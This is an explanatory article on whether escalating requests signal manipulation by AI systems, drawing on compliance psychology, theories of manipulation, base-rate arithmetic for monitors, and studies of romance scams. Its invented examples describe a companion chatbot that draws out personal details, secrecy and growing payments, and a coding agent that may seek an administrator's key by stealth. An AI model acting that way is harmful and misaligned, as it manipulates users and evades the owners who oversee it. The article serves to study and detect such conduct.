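# Escalating requests as a sign of manipulation by AI systems

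## Escalating requests, manipulation and what a warning sign must do

Escalating requests are a series of requests from one asker to one target in which later requests demand more of the target, or give the asker more, than earlier ones. Salespeople, fundraisers and swindlers use them, and psychologists have studied them in experiments since the 1960s. AI systems now make requests of people too, both as chatbots and as agents, which pursue a task by choosing and carrying out actions with tools. If escalating requests reliably accompanied manipulation, they would be a useful warning sign for users and for monitors, the people or programs that watch an AI system's messages, requests or actions and raise alarms.

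In one invented case, a man talks every evening with a companion chatbot. In the first week, it asks him to name it. In the second, it asks for his birthday, employer and phone number. In the third, it asks for £40 to extend its memory of their talks, and a few days later for £200.

In the other case, a programmer tells a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent asks for permission to read one folder, then to write to it. It then asks for an administrator's key to the company's servers, because the test depends on a database it cannot reach.

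The requests escalate in both cases, but this alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because they would arrive in the same order with or without it. The chatbot's operator may have listed every price on the sign-up page, and the agent may have come across the database only after its first repair failed. Or the operator may have designed the friendly first week to lead up to the payments, and the agent may have been trying to get the key from the start.

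### What makes one request larger than another

Requests for money are the easiest to compare, since £200 is plainly more than £40. Effort and risk are harder to compare, although most people would agree that an afternoon's help is more than a minute's, and that a bank password is riskier to share than a birthday. Requests for secrecy are easy to overlook. The man loses nothing that day by agreeing not to mention the chats to a sister, but his silence removes someone who might have objected later. With agents, power is usually what matters. An owner (the person or organisation that decides what an agent may do) can hand over an administrator's key in a few seconds without spending any money, and the agent can then do almost anything on the system.

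Requests can escalate on one of these scales but not on another. A program that tracked only sums of money would flag nothing in the chatbot's first two weeks, when the man gave away the details that an identity thief would want. The definition also misses small requests that add up. Ten requests for £20 each do not escalate, yet they cost as much as one request for £200, and an agent that collects many modest permissions can end up with more power than one that asked once for a large permission.

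### Three sequences with names

In psychology, the foot-in-the-door technique means making a small request first so that the target is more likely to grant a larger one. For example, a canvasser might ask a householder to sign a petition, then return a week later to ask for a donation. Macmillan's textbook section *14.3 Effects of Others' Requests* gives two possible explanations. Agreeing once may create trust, commitment or compassion toward the person who asked. Or it may tie the giver to the cause, because someone who has made a small gesture for a charity starts to feel like one of its supporters. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) describe the first step as an undemanding preparatory act. They note that practitioners have used such techniques in various applied settings to change people's behaviour, so their use is not limited to swindlers.

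In the door-in-the-face technique, the requests shrink instead of growing. The asker opens with a very large request, expects a refusal, and then makes the smaller request they wanted granted from the start. In 1975 Robert Cialdini of Arizona State University and colleagues had research assistants pose as staff of the county's juvenile detention centre and ask strangers on campus to chaperone a group of young offenders on a day trip to the zoo, unpaid. When this was the only request, 83% refused, according to *The Door in the Face Technique* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. More people agreed when the assistants first asked for a much bigger favour. Researchers who later repeated the experiment found the same effect, and *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, links it to the norm of reciprocity, in which the target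 feels bound to make a concession because the asker has made one. Software built to detect growing requests would miss this technique.

Low-balling means worsening the terms of a request after the target has agreed to it. Burger and Caputo (2015) illustrate it with a car sale in which the salesperson agrees on a price with the customer, then claims to have discovered that the owner would lose money and that the car costs $500 more. This counts as escalation because the later version of the request costs the buyer more. It differs from the foot-in-the-door, where the petition was a complete favour in itself, because the car buyer agreed to a deal whose terms were then withdrawn. An AI agent could produce the same pattern by getting approval for an hour of computing time and then reporting that the job needs twenty, whether it was being manipulative or had made a poor estimate.

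### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Whether any of these sequences is manipulative depends on how it influences the target. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the target's reasoning, whereas rational persuasion works through reasons and evidence. Either can produce compliance, which means doing what the asker wants, whether or not one's beliefs have changed. So the man's payment of £200 doesn't show which one the chatbot used.

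Philosophers disagree about how to complete the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised by Robert Noggle in 2026, begins with an example in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and considers ten other tactics. These include making her feel guilty, playing on her fears, threatening to sulk, and leading her to doubt her own judgment. The list includes continual nagging but not a series of growing requests, although several of the ten tactics could easily accompany one.

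Noggle sorts most theories of manipulation into three rough families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason, most plausibly by staying hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that the influence itself is hidden, in that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators hide their motives by projecting intentions that differ from their real ones. The second family treats manipulation as trickery, which plants a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or some other faulty mental state. The third treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion.

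The companion chatbot could fit any of these accounts. The man may not notice that naming the chatbot has made it harder to refuse, so its influence is hidden from him. He may be tricked into taking the question about his employer for small talk when its purpose is to estimate what he can afford. Or the chatbot may openly pressure him by writing that it will be lonely without the upgrade.

None of the accounts fits every case. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, so if nagging counts as manipulation, concealment cannot be essential to it. But if every non-rational influence counts, then so do dressing up for a job interview and graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. The definition above therefore uses the word "impairing", which allows for views such as Jason Hanna's, that the influence must make the target's deliberation worse but need not bypass it entirely.

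An AI system may influence people in ways that look manipulative without anyone having intended it. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a digital platform and keeps whichever ones increase purchases or votes for a candidate. It might well settle on influences that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them deliberately. A chatbot tuned to raise revenue could learn in the same way to ask for small favours first and payments later, without anyone having planned the sequence. Noggle sets out several possible responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates, or say that it manipulates in a looser sense. On Michael Klenk's account, manipulation doesn't require a plan, and an influencer manipulates by disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to the target. One could also blame designers who took too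 little care. These last two approaches are the most practical for someone deciding whether to raise an alarm, because an investigator can examine what a system was built to maximise and what its makers checked without settling whether a chatbot has intentions.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from the manipulative elements of persuasion, which damage a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. Outcome harm comes from what the person then does or believes, and even purely rational persuasion can cause it. In the paper's example, someone persuades another person, with good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal, and neither can know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

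*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper also from Google DeepMind, treats process harm as present in every case of manipulation. Outcome harm depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change goes against the target's interest. Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits certain manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The team also measures the process, using eight manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, but escalating requests are not among them.

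The size of the last request in an escalating series is good evidence of the possible damage, but much weaker evidence of how the asker obtained agreement. An administrator's key, for example, is dangerous even in the hands of an honest agent, which may make mistakes. An owner may therefore have good reason to stop and think about a large request at the end of a series without having good reason to suspect manipulation.

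### Would the series survive disclosure?

In a manipulative series of requests, the asker has the final request in mind from the outset, conceals it, and uses the early favours to make refusal harder without giving the target a better reason to agree. In an honest series, the request grows because trust or knowledge has grown. For example, the programmer has watched the agent make two sensible edits, or the agent has found a database that nobody mentioned. These early steps produce evidence that bears on whether to grant the next request.

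One way to test the difference is to ask whether the target would still have gone along if the asker had disclosed at the start what the final request would be.

A therapist treating a fear of spiders might begin with a photograph, move on to a spider in a closed jar, and finish with a spider on the patient's hand. Each step asks more than the last, but the series easily survives disclosure, because therapist and patient can plan the steps together at the first session. Knowing where they lead is arguably part of the treatment. A free software trial passes this test if the sign-up page states the price and the date of the first payment, but fails if the seller hides a renewal fee that would have stopped many customers from starting. Giving a new employee the keys to the building after three months' probation presents no problem.

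Charity appeals are a harder case. Suppose the canvasser had said, "Please sign this petition, and next week I shall ask you for £20." Some householders would sign anyway because they care about the cause, but others would refuse. If a fair share of the donations depends on householders not expecting the second request, the appeal relies on something other than the charity's merits, however good the charity is. Similarly, Harvard's Program on Negotiation expects the door-in-the-face technique to lose some of its effect over time if people detect it.

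The test gives a fairly clear answer for the chatbot in the opening cases and a less clear one for the agent. If the chatbot had announced in the first week that it would ask for £240 by the end of the month, the man could have taken that into account when deciding. An operator's unwillingness to let it say so suggests that the requests relied on his not knowing what was coming. The agent did not know about the database, so it may have had nothing to disclose except that the repair might need wider access. Good security practice even encourages this kind of series. Under the rule of least privilege, a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs, so a program that follows the rule will request more as the task changes.

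The test also misses open pressure, such as that of the nagging teenager, who disclosed the final request on day one. It can flag a well-meant series of requests too, such as one in which a frightened patient would have walked out if told about the spider on the hand. Noggle's discussion suggests that good intentions do not settle that case, since manipulating someone for their own benefit may still be wrong to some degree. A monitor with only a transcript cannot run the test, because it depends on what the person would have done if told the final request at the start. The monitor can instead check whether the asker stated the final request early on, or require the asker to do so.

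Even with full information, the verdict on whether a request is manipulative may be mixed. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. They also expect long conversations with AI systems to allow persuasion in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps. Each step may look harmless on its own, which is a reason to examine the whole series of requests.

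### The arithmetic of an alarm

Because honest askers escalate too, the usefulness of escalation as a warning sign depends on how often each kind of asker does it, and on how many manipulative askers there are to begin with. An example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and that requests escalate in 80% of manipulative conversations and in 10% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, the counts come out like this:

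| | Requests escalate | Requests do not escalate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,070 | 89,930 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are manipulative, here 0.1%. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that a detector flags, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are manipulative. A detector that flags every escalating conversation raises 10,070 alarms, of which 80 are correct, so its precision is about 0.8%. A reviewer would have to read about 126 flagged conversations for each manipulative one.

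This result surprises most people because the sign looks strong. Escalation is 8 times as common in manipulative conversations as in honest ones (80% versus 10%), a figure called the likelihood ratio. Before anyone looks at the requests, the odds that a conversation is manipulative are 1 to 999. Escalation multiplies those odds by 8, giving 8 to 999, which is again a probability of about 0.8%. Manipulation is then roughly eight times as likely as before, but still very unlikely. The absence of escalation is also informative, since only about 1 in 4,500 conversations without it is manipulative.

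Studies of detection software often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Ties count half, so guessing gives 50%. When the only score is whether requests escalate, a manipulative conversation outscores an honest one with probability 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The two tie 26% of the time, and half of that is 13%, so the AUC is 85%. Yet the same detector's alarms are wrong more than 99 times in 100. The AUC doesn't account for the base rate, so it can stay the same while precision rises or falls sharply with the share of manipulators in the traffic.

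Suppose that a company applies the sign only to conversations that users have already complained about, and that 1 in 10 of those is manipulative. The odds start at 1 to 9, escalation raises them to 8 to 9, and precision rises to 47%, even though the sign itself hasn't changed. To reach even 50% precision in general traffic, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.08%, so that fewer than one honest conversation in 1,000 escalated. So low a rate is hard to believe, because requests also escalate honestly in trials, therapy and ordinary fundraising.

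A second sign helps a great deal if it is independent of escalation. If the asker urges the user to keep the matter secret in 50% of manipulative conversations and 1% of honest ones (again, invented figures), the likelihood ratio is 50. A plea for secrecy then appears in 40 of the 80 manipulative conversations that escalate and in about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones that do. Precision is now 40 out of 140, or 29%. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives the same result, since 8 times 50 is 400, which turns prior odds of 1 to 999 into 400 to 999. However, requiring both signs catches only 40 of the 100 manipulative conversations, while escalation alone catches 80.

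Independence here means that, among honest conversations, pleas for secrecy are no more common in those that escalate than in those that don't, and that the same is true among manipulative ones. This assumption is often false. Honest conversations with escalating requests may be more personal, so people naturally ask for discretion. If 5% of honest escalating conversations contained such a plea, about 500 would show both signs, and precision would drop to around 7%.

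How precise an alarm must be depends on the response it triggers. Cutting off every conversation that escalates would interrupt about 125 honest ones for each manipulative one, which few users would tolerate. A short notice suggesting that the user talk to a friend before paying would take each of those 125 people only a few seconds to read, so it might be worth showing even though only 0.8% of escalating conversations are manipulative. Likewise, an owner who pauses over any request for an administrator's key loses only a minute or two when the agent is honest, so the pause is acceptable even if most of these requests are honest.

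Replacing the invented numbers with evidence requires keeping three questions separate. The first is whether escalation works, meaning that people who have granted small requests become more likely to grant a large one. If it does, manipulators have a reason to use it, but so do therapists and fundraisers. The second is whether manipulators, human or artificial, do use it. Records of their conduct could provide a figure to replace the 80%, but not the 10%. The third is whether escalation distinguishes manipulators from honest askers, which requires also counting how often honest requests grow.

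## Experiments on people: small requests before large ones

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique in 1966, and later researchers have mostly kept to their design. The experimenter makes a small request to some people, chosen at random, then makes a large request to everyone and compares how many in each group agree to the large one. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so a sizeable difference in agreement probably comes from the small request.

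### The household inventory and the road sign

For the first experiment, Freedman and Fraser chose 156 housewives in Palo Alto, California, at random from the telephone directory. A man who claimed to represent a consumers' group made the large request, which was to let five or six of his colleagues spend two hours in the woman's home counting and classifying her household products. About 22% of the women agreed when he had not contacted them before. Among women who had answered a few of his questions about household soaps three days earlier, 53% agreed.

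These women had also spoken to the caller before, so perhaps they agreed because he was no longer a complete stranger. Freedman and Fraser tested this with two more groups. In one, the caller described his organisation and asked for nothing, and 28% later agreed to the inventory. In the other, he asked whether the woman would answer some questions, then said he was only lining up respondents and hung up, and 33% later agreed. According to Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, neither figure was significantly higher than the control group's. Familiarity therefore seems to explain little of the rise, and agreeing to answer questions had less effect than answering them.

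The second experiment involved 112 residents of Palo Alto. The large request was to have a huge, badly lettered road-safety sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign would hide most of the house. Two weeks earlier, four of the five groups had heard a small request, either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition. The small sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

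| Small request two weeks earlier | People in group | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 25 | 76% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 23 | 48% |
| Display a small sign about California's beauty | 21 | 48% |
| Sign a petition about California's beauty | 19 | 47% |
| None | 24 | 17% |

The groups were small: the 76% was 19 of 25 people and the 17% was 4 of 24, so the 95% confidence intervals run from about 57% to 89% and from about 7% to 36%. The results are even less certain because the researchers assigned whole blocks of houses to each group, and neighbours tend to resemble one another. Still, the gap between the top and bottom groups is wide enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

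Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the original paper, points out that Freedman and Fraser counted everyone who heard the small request in the sign study, including those who refused it. They did the same in the inventory study. Textbooks often present the sign study instead as showing what happens after people agree to a small request. Counting everyone is the right way to measure the effect of asking. People who agree to one favour are probably more obliging to begin with, so comparing only them with the control group would confuse the effect of the request with a difference in character.

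The inventory study gives enough detail to estimate how much this matters. About two-thirds of the women agreed to the soap questions, and none of those who refused later agreed to the inventory. The overall 53% therefore came entirely from the willing two-thirds, of whom about 79% agreed. If the other third would have refused the inventory even without being asked about soap, then the control group's 22% also came from its willing two-thirds, of whom about 33% agreed. The small request would then have raised agreement among willing women from 33% to 79%. This is a large effect, but smaller than the jump from 22% to 79% that comes from comparing willing women with the whole control group.

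The refusals also suggest that small requests can be used to filter people rather than persuade them. A swindler who contacts thousands of people can start with a trivial question and drop everyone who ignores it. The requests to the remaining people would grow over time even if answering the question had made nobody more willing to pay. If swindlers do escalate, they may do so partly to save effort.

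In the sign study, a different person made the large request and acted as though the visits were unrelated, so residents weren't agreeing out of obligation to the first visitor. The definition of escalating requests assumes a single asker, so it doesn't cover a series like this, and a monitor that followed one account at a time would miss it.

### Why a small favour might lead to a larger one

*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviewed this research and identified six processes that a small request may trigger: self-perception, attributions, consistency, commitment, reactance and conformity. These processes lead to different predictions about when the technique should work.

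Freedman and Fraser's explanation was essentially self-perception, which the psychologist Daryl Bem later developed into a general theory. Bem argued that people often learn about their own attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they do. Dolinski gives the example of a woman who is unsure whether she likes soap operas and concludes that she must, since she watches them every day. She would reason differently if a company paid her to watch. Likewise, a resident who puts up a small sign without pay or pressure may decide that she is what Freedman and Fraser called "the kind of person who does this sort of thing" and act accordingly when the next visitor calls.

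On this account, the effect should persist after a delay and when someone else makes the second request, as it did in the sign study. Doing a favour should matter more than promising one, which fits the inventory study's results (53% against 33%). Payment should weaken the effect by changing people's attributions (their explanations of why someone acted), since the money then explains the favour. A more demanding first favour should work better, because it is stronger evidence of what the person is like.

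Dillard and colleagues (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, tested some of these expectations with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. As expected, success depended on whether people received an incentive for the first favour, but the expected link with effort did not appear. They concluded that self-perception theory was seriously flawed as an explanation. Gamian-Wilk's review, *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, is more favourable to the theory. She argues that changes in self-image can raise compliance, but also that there may be two separate foot-in-the-door strategies with different mechanisms.

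A simpler explanation is that people like their actions to be consistent, so someone who has supported road safety once would find it awkward to refuse the next time. If so, the effect should be strongest when both requests serve the same cause. The 76% in the sign study fits this expectation, but the 47% who agreed after signing a petition about California's beauty does not, because wanting a beautiful state is consistent with refusing an ugly sign. Either those residents had come to see themselves as helpful people in general, or something other than consistency led them to agree.

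Many psychologists have explained the desire for consistency through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are supposed to feel when their actions clash with their attitudes. In a standard test called induced compliance, participants write an essay against their own views. According to the theory, those who feel free to refuse should change their attitudes more than those who feel they have no choice, because they cannot blame the experimenter for the clash. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran this test with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). They found no significant difference in attitude between the high-choice and low-choice groups, although the classic experiments had found one.

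This failure removes some of the support for the consistency account, but the study did not test the foot-in-the-door effect itself. None of the 39 laboratories followed a small request with a large one, and they measured attitudes rather than compliance. The essay-writers were also arguing against their own beliefs, whereas most people who sign a road-safety petition approve of road safety and have no conflict to resolve. The result matters most for the claim that a first step binds people because they feel they chose it freely. Participants who wrote against their views ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote a neutral essay, so people's actions may still influence what they think, whether or not they feel free.

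Commitment theorists hold that an act commits a person to a course of action when the person feels free to refuse and has no outside reason for agreeing. But a token act might instead make people less likely to do more, because they feel they have done their part. Critics of online campaigns call this slacktivism. Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022) tested these competing predictions in three experiments on blood donation, reported in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*

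In the first of three experiments, 184 people on a Swiss university campus read a story about either helping an old person or trying to impress a job interviewer. A research assistant asked half of them to wear a badge supporting blood donation, then asked everyone to volunteer a few hours for an awareness campaign. The badge roughly quadrupled the odds of volunteering among those who had read about helping, although the confidence interval ran from 1.35 to 12.27, and made no detectable difference among those who had read about the interview. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant, so this experiment alone doesn't show that motive matters. When the team combined all three experiments, a small act generally increased later support if people were thinking about helping, and had no effect or reduced it if they were thinking about making an impression.

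Burger's other two processes can also either raise or lower compliance with the second request. Reactance is the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away one's freedom to refuse. It should make a quick second request from the same person risky, because the target may feel used. Conformity depends on what the target believes other people do, so the first request should raise compliance if the asker mentions that most of the neighbours have helped and lower it if the asker mentions that most have refused.

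Burger concludes that the six processes together can explain why a small first request sometimes increases compliance, sometimes fails to and sometimes reduces it. That may be true, but a theory with six processes, some of which raise compliance while others lower it, can fit almost any result after the fact. It gives a monitor little help in predicting whether a particular series of requests will sway a particular person.

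### How large the effect is

Dillard and colleagues found that, even under the best conditions, the foot-in-the-door technique had an average effect of r = .17. Here r is the correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They also found that the technique worked only for prosocial requests, which serve a good cause or help other people, and that the time between the two requests made no difference.

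Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, reached a similar figure with newer methods. They asked more broadly whether doing something good makes people behave better or worse afterwards. Of the 217 results in their analysis of good first deeds, 37 came from foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests. These averaged g = −0.44 (95% confidence interval −0.59 to −0.29), where g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The team gave a negative sign to results in which people went on behaving well after a good deed, so −0.44 means that people who had granted a small request were more likely to grant the next one.

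Both figures are easier to grasp as percentages, assuming that 30% of people would agree to a large request with no preparation. For two groups of equal size, the difference between their rates of agreement is 2r√(p(1 − p)), where p is the average of the two rates. An r of .17 therefore corresponds to a rise from 30% to about 47%. Multiplying g by π/√3, or about 1.81, gives the natural logarithm of an odds ratio. A g of 0.44 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.2, or a rise from 30% to about 49%. The confidence interval corresponds to rates from 42% to 56%.

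For every 100 people asked, making the small request first persuades perhaps 17 to 19 who would otherwise have refused. About half still refuse, and 30 would have agreed anyway. The early experiments found much larger effects. The odds of agreeing rose about fourfold in the inventory study and about sixteenfold in the sign study's group with the largest effect.

Results also differ a good deal between studies. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.35. If those effects follow a bell curve around 0.44, then in about one setting in ten, starting with a small request would make people less likely to agree to the large one.

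Publication bias could have inflated the average, since researchers are more likely to publish a study that found something. Ferguson and colleagues tested the foot-in-the-door results for statistical signs of this bias and found none. However, none of the unpublished results they collected came from foot-in-the-door experiments. These experiments were also small, with a median of 74 participants, and many were decades old. In other kinds of study, where people might recall a good deed or write about their own virtues, the average effect on later good behaviour was close to zero. Perhaps the effect requires an actual request and an actual agreement. The older literature may also exaggerate it.

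The synthesis covers only experiments in which both requests came in the same session, to exclude other events that might have influenced people in between. This leaves out both of Freedman and Fraser's studies. It also makes the result more relevant to a single conversation with a chatbot than to a month of evening talks. For those, the best evidence is the older finding that delay between the requests made no difference.

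Direct replications, which repeat an experiment as closely as possible, give weaker support for the effect. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the small request raised compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland. By 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and compliance in general had fallen. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski add that no one has matched the size of Freedman and Fraser's original effect.

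The replication is good evidence that the 1966 figures do not carry over to other times and places, but weaker evidence about requests that people might reasonably grant. As Macmillan Learning notes, it used the household inventory, and it is hard to imagine many women today letting five or six unknown men search their homes because of a telephone call. If almost everyone refuses a request, asking about soap first is unlikely to make a visible difference.

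The restriction to good causes matters more for judging AI systems. Most of this evidence concerns people who gave time, blood or money to help others, often at the request of someone who appeared to represent a charity. A chatbot that asks for £200 to extend its own memory is selling something, and the experiments give much less reason to think that a small first purchase would make people more likely to pay. But a seller can disguise a sale as a good cause, for example by having the chatbot say the payment will keep it alive.

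### Starting with the large request instead

In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the 1975 door-in-the-face experiment, which asked people to chaperone young offenders on a trip to the zoo. The original involved 72 students. Genschow's team approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus, according to his account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Some were first asked to volunteer regularly at a detention centre for two years, and refused. They were then more likely to agree to the zoo trip than people asked only about the trip, and the rates were close to those in the original.

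A third group in Cologne first heard another request about as small as the zoo trip. They, too, agreed less often than people who had turned down the extreme request, so asking twice was not enough to produce the effect. This supports the explanation that people respond to a concession, because only the asker who reduced the request from two years to an afternoon had made one.

*50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found an average effect of r = .14 across 89 comparisons of what people said they would do, and r = .08 across 53 comparisons of what they actually did. An earlier meta-analysis, *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), found an effect of .126 on verbal agreement and .052 on behaviour, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. The table converts the main estimates for both techniques to percentages, again for a request that 30%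 of people would grant without preparation.

| Technique | Source | Average effect | Agreement rises from 30% to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small request first | Dillard and colleagues | r = .17 | 47% |
| Small request first, good causes only | Ferguson and colleagues | g = 0.44 | 49% |
| Large request first | Dillard and colleagues | r = .15 | 45% |
| Large request first, verbal agreement | 50-year review | r = .14 | 43% |
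| Large request first, actual behaviour | 50-year review | r = .08 | 38% |

The last two rows suggest that agreement overstates what an asker eventually gets, and the same caution applies to the foot-in-the-door technique. Freedman and Fraser measured whether people agreed to the inventory or the sign, and Ferguson and colleagues counted signing up for a future task as real behaviour if the request seemed genuine. In the Swiss badge experiment, Moussaoui and colleagues found that 68% of those who accepted a badge never wore it. These averages therefore overstate how much a swindler who needs a bank transfer gains from a promise.

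The foot-in-the-door and the door-in-the-face are about equally effective at getting verbal agreement, so a manipulator doesn't need to escalate. The choice between them may depend on how much time the manipulator has. Dillard and colleagues found that the door-in-the-face worked only when the second request followed soon after the first, whereas delay did not affect the foot-in-the-door. A manipulator with ten minutes could use either, but one who expects to talk to the target for weeks has more reason to start with a small request. Software would need access to all those weeks of conversation to detect the slower escalation.

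However strong the effect, experiments of this kind cannot show whether a small request before a large one is a useful warning sign, because they do not measure how often honest and dishonest people use the technique. In the sign study, Freedman and Fraser planned for 88 of the 112 residents to receive a small request first, so that proportion does not measure how often fundraisers, salespeople or swindlers do the same. Nor did the researchers compare honest askers with dishonest ones, since every resident met someone following the same script. If anything, the restriction of the effect to good causes suggests that honest charities have the most to gain from the technique.

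### Long series of small steps

A companion chatbot or a coding agent might make dozens of requests rather than two, each only slightly larger than the one before. The best-known experiment with that many steps is Stanley Milgram's study of obedience in the 1960s. W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority* explains that Milgram began with an interest in conformity. In earlier experiments by Solomon Asch, participants had given wrong answers about the lengths of lines to fit in with a group, and Milgram wondered whether social pressure could make people do something far more serious.

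Volunteers believed they were taking part in research on learning. The experimenter told them to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks were not real, but the volunteers did not know this. They began with a switch marked 15 volts and moved up 15 volts at a time, to a maximum of 450. *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* (Smith, 2017) reports that in one version, 26 of the 40 participants went up to 450 volts, two steps past the switch labelled "Danger: severe shock". In the Polish replication it describes, 90% gave the highest shock on offer.

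One explanation is that the switches work as a long series of small requests, which *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (Grzyb and Dolinski) calls "multiple foot-in-the-door". Each shock is almost the same as the last, so someone who has just given 300 volts has little reason to refuse 315. To stop at any point, the participant would have to explain why this shock was wrong when the previous one was acceptable.

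The explanation is plausible, but Grzyb and Dolinski themselves write that nobody had yet demonstrated it empirically. Milgram's basic procedure could not test it, because every participant went through the same gradual increase in shocks. An experimenter would have to ask some people to give a strong shock straight away and compare their obedience with that of people who had worked up to it. If both groups obeyed equally often, the steps would not be the cause. The high obedience rate in Poland shows that people still obey, but it doesn't explain why.

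Other features of the situation could have produced the same behaviour. The experimenter was present throughout and spoke with the authority of science, and some participants may have continued because they dreaded openly confronting him. The final switch was also visible from the beginning, so participants could see how far the series might go. This makes the experiment a poor model of a series with a hidden final request.

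### Whether people notice gradual change

A long series of requests might also succeed because the people who should object do not notice how far things have moved. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested this in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009). Participants acted as auditors, approving or rejecting estimates of how much money was in a jar, made by another person who had an incentive to estimate too high. In some sessions the estimates crept up over many rounds, and in others they jumped to the same inflated level. Participants were more likely to accept inflated estimates when these had risen gradually.

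Each estimate looked reasonable to these auditors when compared with the one before it, although it would have looked suspicious when compared with the first. An owner who reviews an agent's requests one at a time, and may approve most of them out of habit, is in a similar position.

The finding needs independent support before anyone relies heavily on it. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies the misconduct, and the investigation did not cover the 2009 paper.

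In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh and colleagues gave participants several rounds of a task in which they could cheat. People whose temptations grew step by step cheated more than people who suddenly faced a large one. The researchers traced this to moral disengagement, the habit of finding excuses that make an act seem acceptable. A person who has excused a small lie can reuse the excuse for a slightly larger one. The effect was weaker when the researchers first put people into a cautious frame of mind, focused on avoiding mistakes.

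The two studies suggest different problems for an owner. If the auditors failed to notice the change, showing an owner the first request beside the latest one should help. A program can do this easily, since it can store every request and is not influenced by how small the last step was. If owners behave more like Welsh's participants, they may notice that an agent has gone from reading one folder to asking for an administrator's key, and still approve the key because they can reuse their justification for the previous approval. A reminder of the first request would help them less than having to give a new reason for the latest one, or handing the decision to a colleague who approved none of the earlier steps.

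## Reports, interviews and transcripts of scams

Romance fraudsters pretend to fall in love with people online to take their money. They often message a target for weeks or months, which makes their scams the closest human parallel to a companion chatbot that starts by asking for small favours and ends by asking for large payments.

Researchers have studied these scams through victims' reports, interviews, and transcripts collected by people who pose as victims. Victims can describe what happened after they paid, but they rely on memory and already know how the scam ended. The transcripts include every message, but they don't show what the scammer would have demanded after a payment, because the people posing as victims never pay.

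### Stage models of romance fraud

Whitty's *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* divides the crime into five stages. The scammer creates an attractive profile, grooms the victim by building trust, and then asks for money in a stage called the sting. Some scammers go on to abuse the victim sexually, for example on camera. In the last stage, the victim learns that the relationship was false. Whitty based the model on posts from an online support group, interviews with victims, and an interview with an officer of Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency.

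These stages put trust before money, but they don't establish whether the requests for money grow. *Tainted Love* (Bilz, Shepherd and Johnson, 2023), a systematic review of 44 studies, reports that Whitty found more than one pattern. Some scammers began with a small request to test the victim's willingness to pay. Others asked for a large amount first, then negotiated it down, which looks more like the door-in-the-face technique.

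Other researchers in the review describe different kinds of escalation. Carter analysed a single conversation between a scammer and a victim, and found that the scammer first hinted at needing money and later asked for it outright, with stories of injury and urgency. Kopp and colleagues argue that scammers tell two stories at once, one about love and one about money, and that victims who keep paying come to see the transfers as contributions to the relationship. On that account, the payments can become a habit without getting larger.

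In Whitty's later work, not every victim goes through every stage, and sexual abuse in particular depends on the victim and on how the scammer has set up the fraud. *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013) also suggests that victims may keep paying because they seem to be one payment away from meeting a partner, much as gamblers who nearly win tend to keep playing. If so, a series of growing demands could succeed because the prize seems close, whether or not the first demand was small.

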